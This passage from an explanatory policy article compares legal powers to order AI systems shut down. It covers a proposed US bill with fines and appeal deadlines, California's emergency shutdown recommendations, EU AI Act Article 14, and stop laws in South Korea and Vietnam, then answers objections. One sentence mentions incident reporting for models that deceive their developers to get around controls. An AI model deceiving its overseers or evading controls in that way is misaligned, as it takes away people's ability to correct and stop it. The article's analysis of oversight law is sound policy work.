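A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The higher fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 15 percent for a company with $50 billion, so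 a very large company might prefer to pay the fine rather than obey.

Perez finds several gaps in the bill. Orders would go to the company that operates the AI, not to the companies that supply its computing power or carry its requests to other services. The bill also sets no sequence for the measures, no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for resuming operation.

The bill is still a proposal. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

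### California's recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to halt a large model, its training and every modified version under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Five days later he appointed four outside experts to advise on the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes a mandatory emergency shutoff for the most advanced models as a proposal under consideration.

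The recommendations followed on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. It would also set minimum safety standards and require independent testing. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), officials could order the shutdown of systems they deem dangerous. This test is looser than the federal bill's list of incidents, and the legislature would need to define it.

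The executive order did not create the shutdown power, and the recommendations need legislation to take effect. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That law does not let the officials who receive these reports stop the model.

### Article 14 and laws in Asia

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and lending, to build in a stop button or similar procedure for the people who oversee the system. The organisation that uses the system assigns these overseers. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

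Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Perez points out that Article 14 requires a stop button but does not specify what evidence should lead someone to press it, or give any public authority the power to do so. The European Commission can, however, make the supplier of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Taking a product off the market is a slow way to stop an agent that is already running.

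South Korea and Vietnam let officials intervene more directly:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who may order or carry out a stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Proposed | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |
| California's recommendations | Proposed | The state | In an emergency |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted but not yet applicable | The overseer assigned by the user organisation | Not specified |
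| South Korea's informatisation law | In force | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Developers, suppliers and state agencies | After a serious incident |

Korea's law allows a stop order as soon as harm is imminent. But so many agency heads can issue one that each may expect another to act. Under the law, the science minister can also recommend but not require that companies build in an emergency shutdown, so a company might receive an order it cannot carry out.

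Binding rules on stopping AI systems are rare. Perez examined 40 sets of AI rules, including laws, standards and company policies, and found binding provisions on stopping in only seven. Britain, Canada and India had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the term "kill switch" say it misleads people about what a stop involves. Perez argues it makes a problem of law and organisation sound like a search for a reliable button. A government that believes it has such a button may neglect the slower work of deciding who stops which part of a system. Supporters can reply that the federal bill, despite its title, lists several measures of different strength. Even so, an order to the model's developer would not have stopped the hourly reorders from the wholesaler's agent, because that job ran in another company's cloud.

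Others fear that governments will abuse the power. An official could shut down a model to punish its developer or help a competitor, and court review may come too late or have little effect. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt.

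Supporters of a shutdown law reply that without one, the decision is left to companies with a financial interest in carrying on. Newsom compares this to letting "the fox" guard the henhouse. The order to Anthropic shows that a government without a specific law may use whatever other power it has. A law can limit officials by defining the grounds for an order and giving companies a right to challenge it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

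H.R. 9917 meets only part of that standard. A company that complained at once might wait five days for an answer while its customers left. Perez suggests that an emergency order should state its reasons, name the activity to stop and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. An expiry date would protect companies better than the bill's appeal process does, because the government would have to justify keeping the system off.

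The third objection is that people may depend on the system. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need help first, shutting it down could cost lives. Officials may therefore not dare to give the order, so dependence on a model weakens the switch even if nobody tampers with it. Supporters can answer that hospitals need a fallback anyway for power cuts and cyberattacks. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting urgent patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Hospitals would then have to pay staff to practise regularly without the model.
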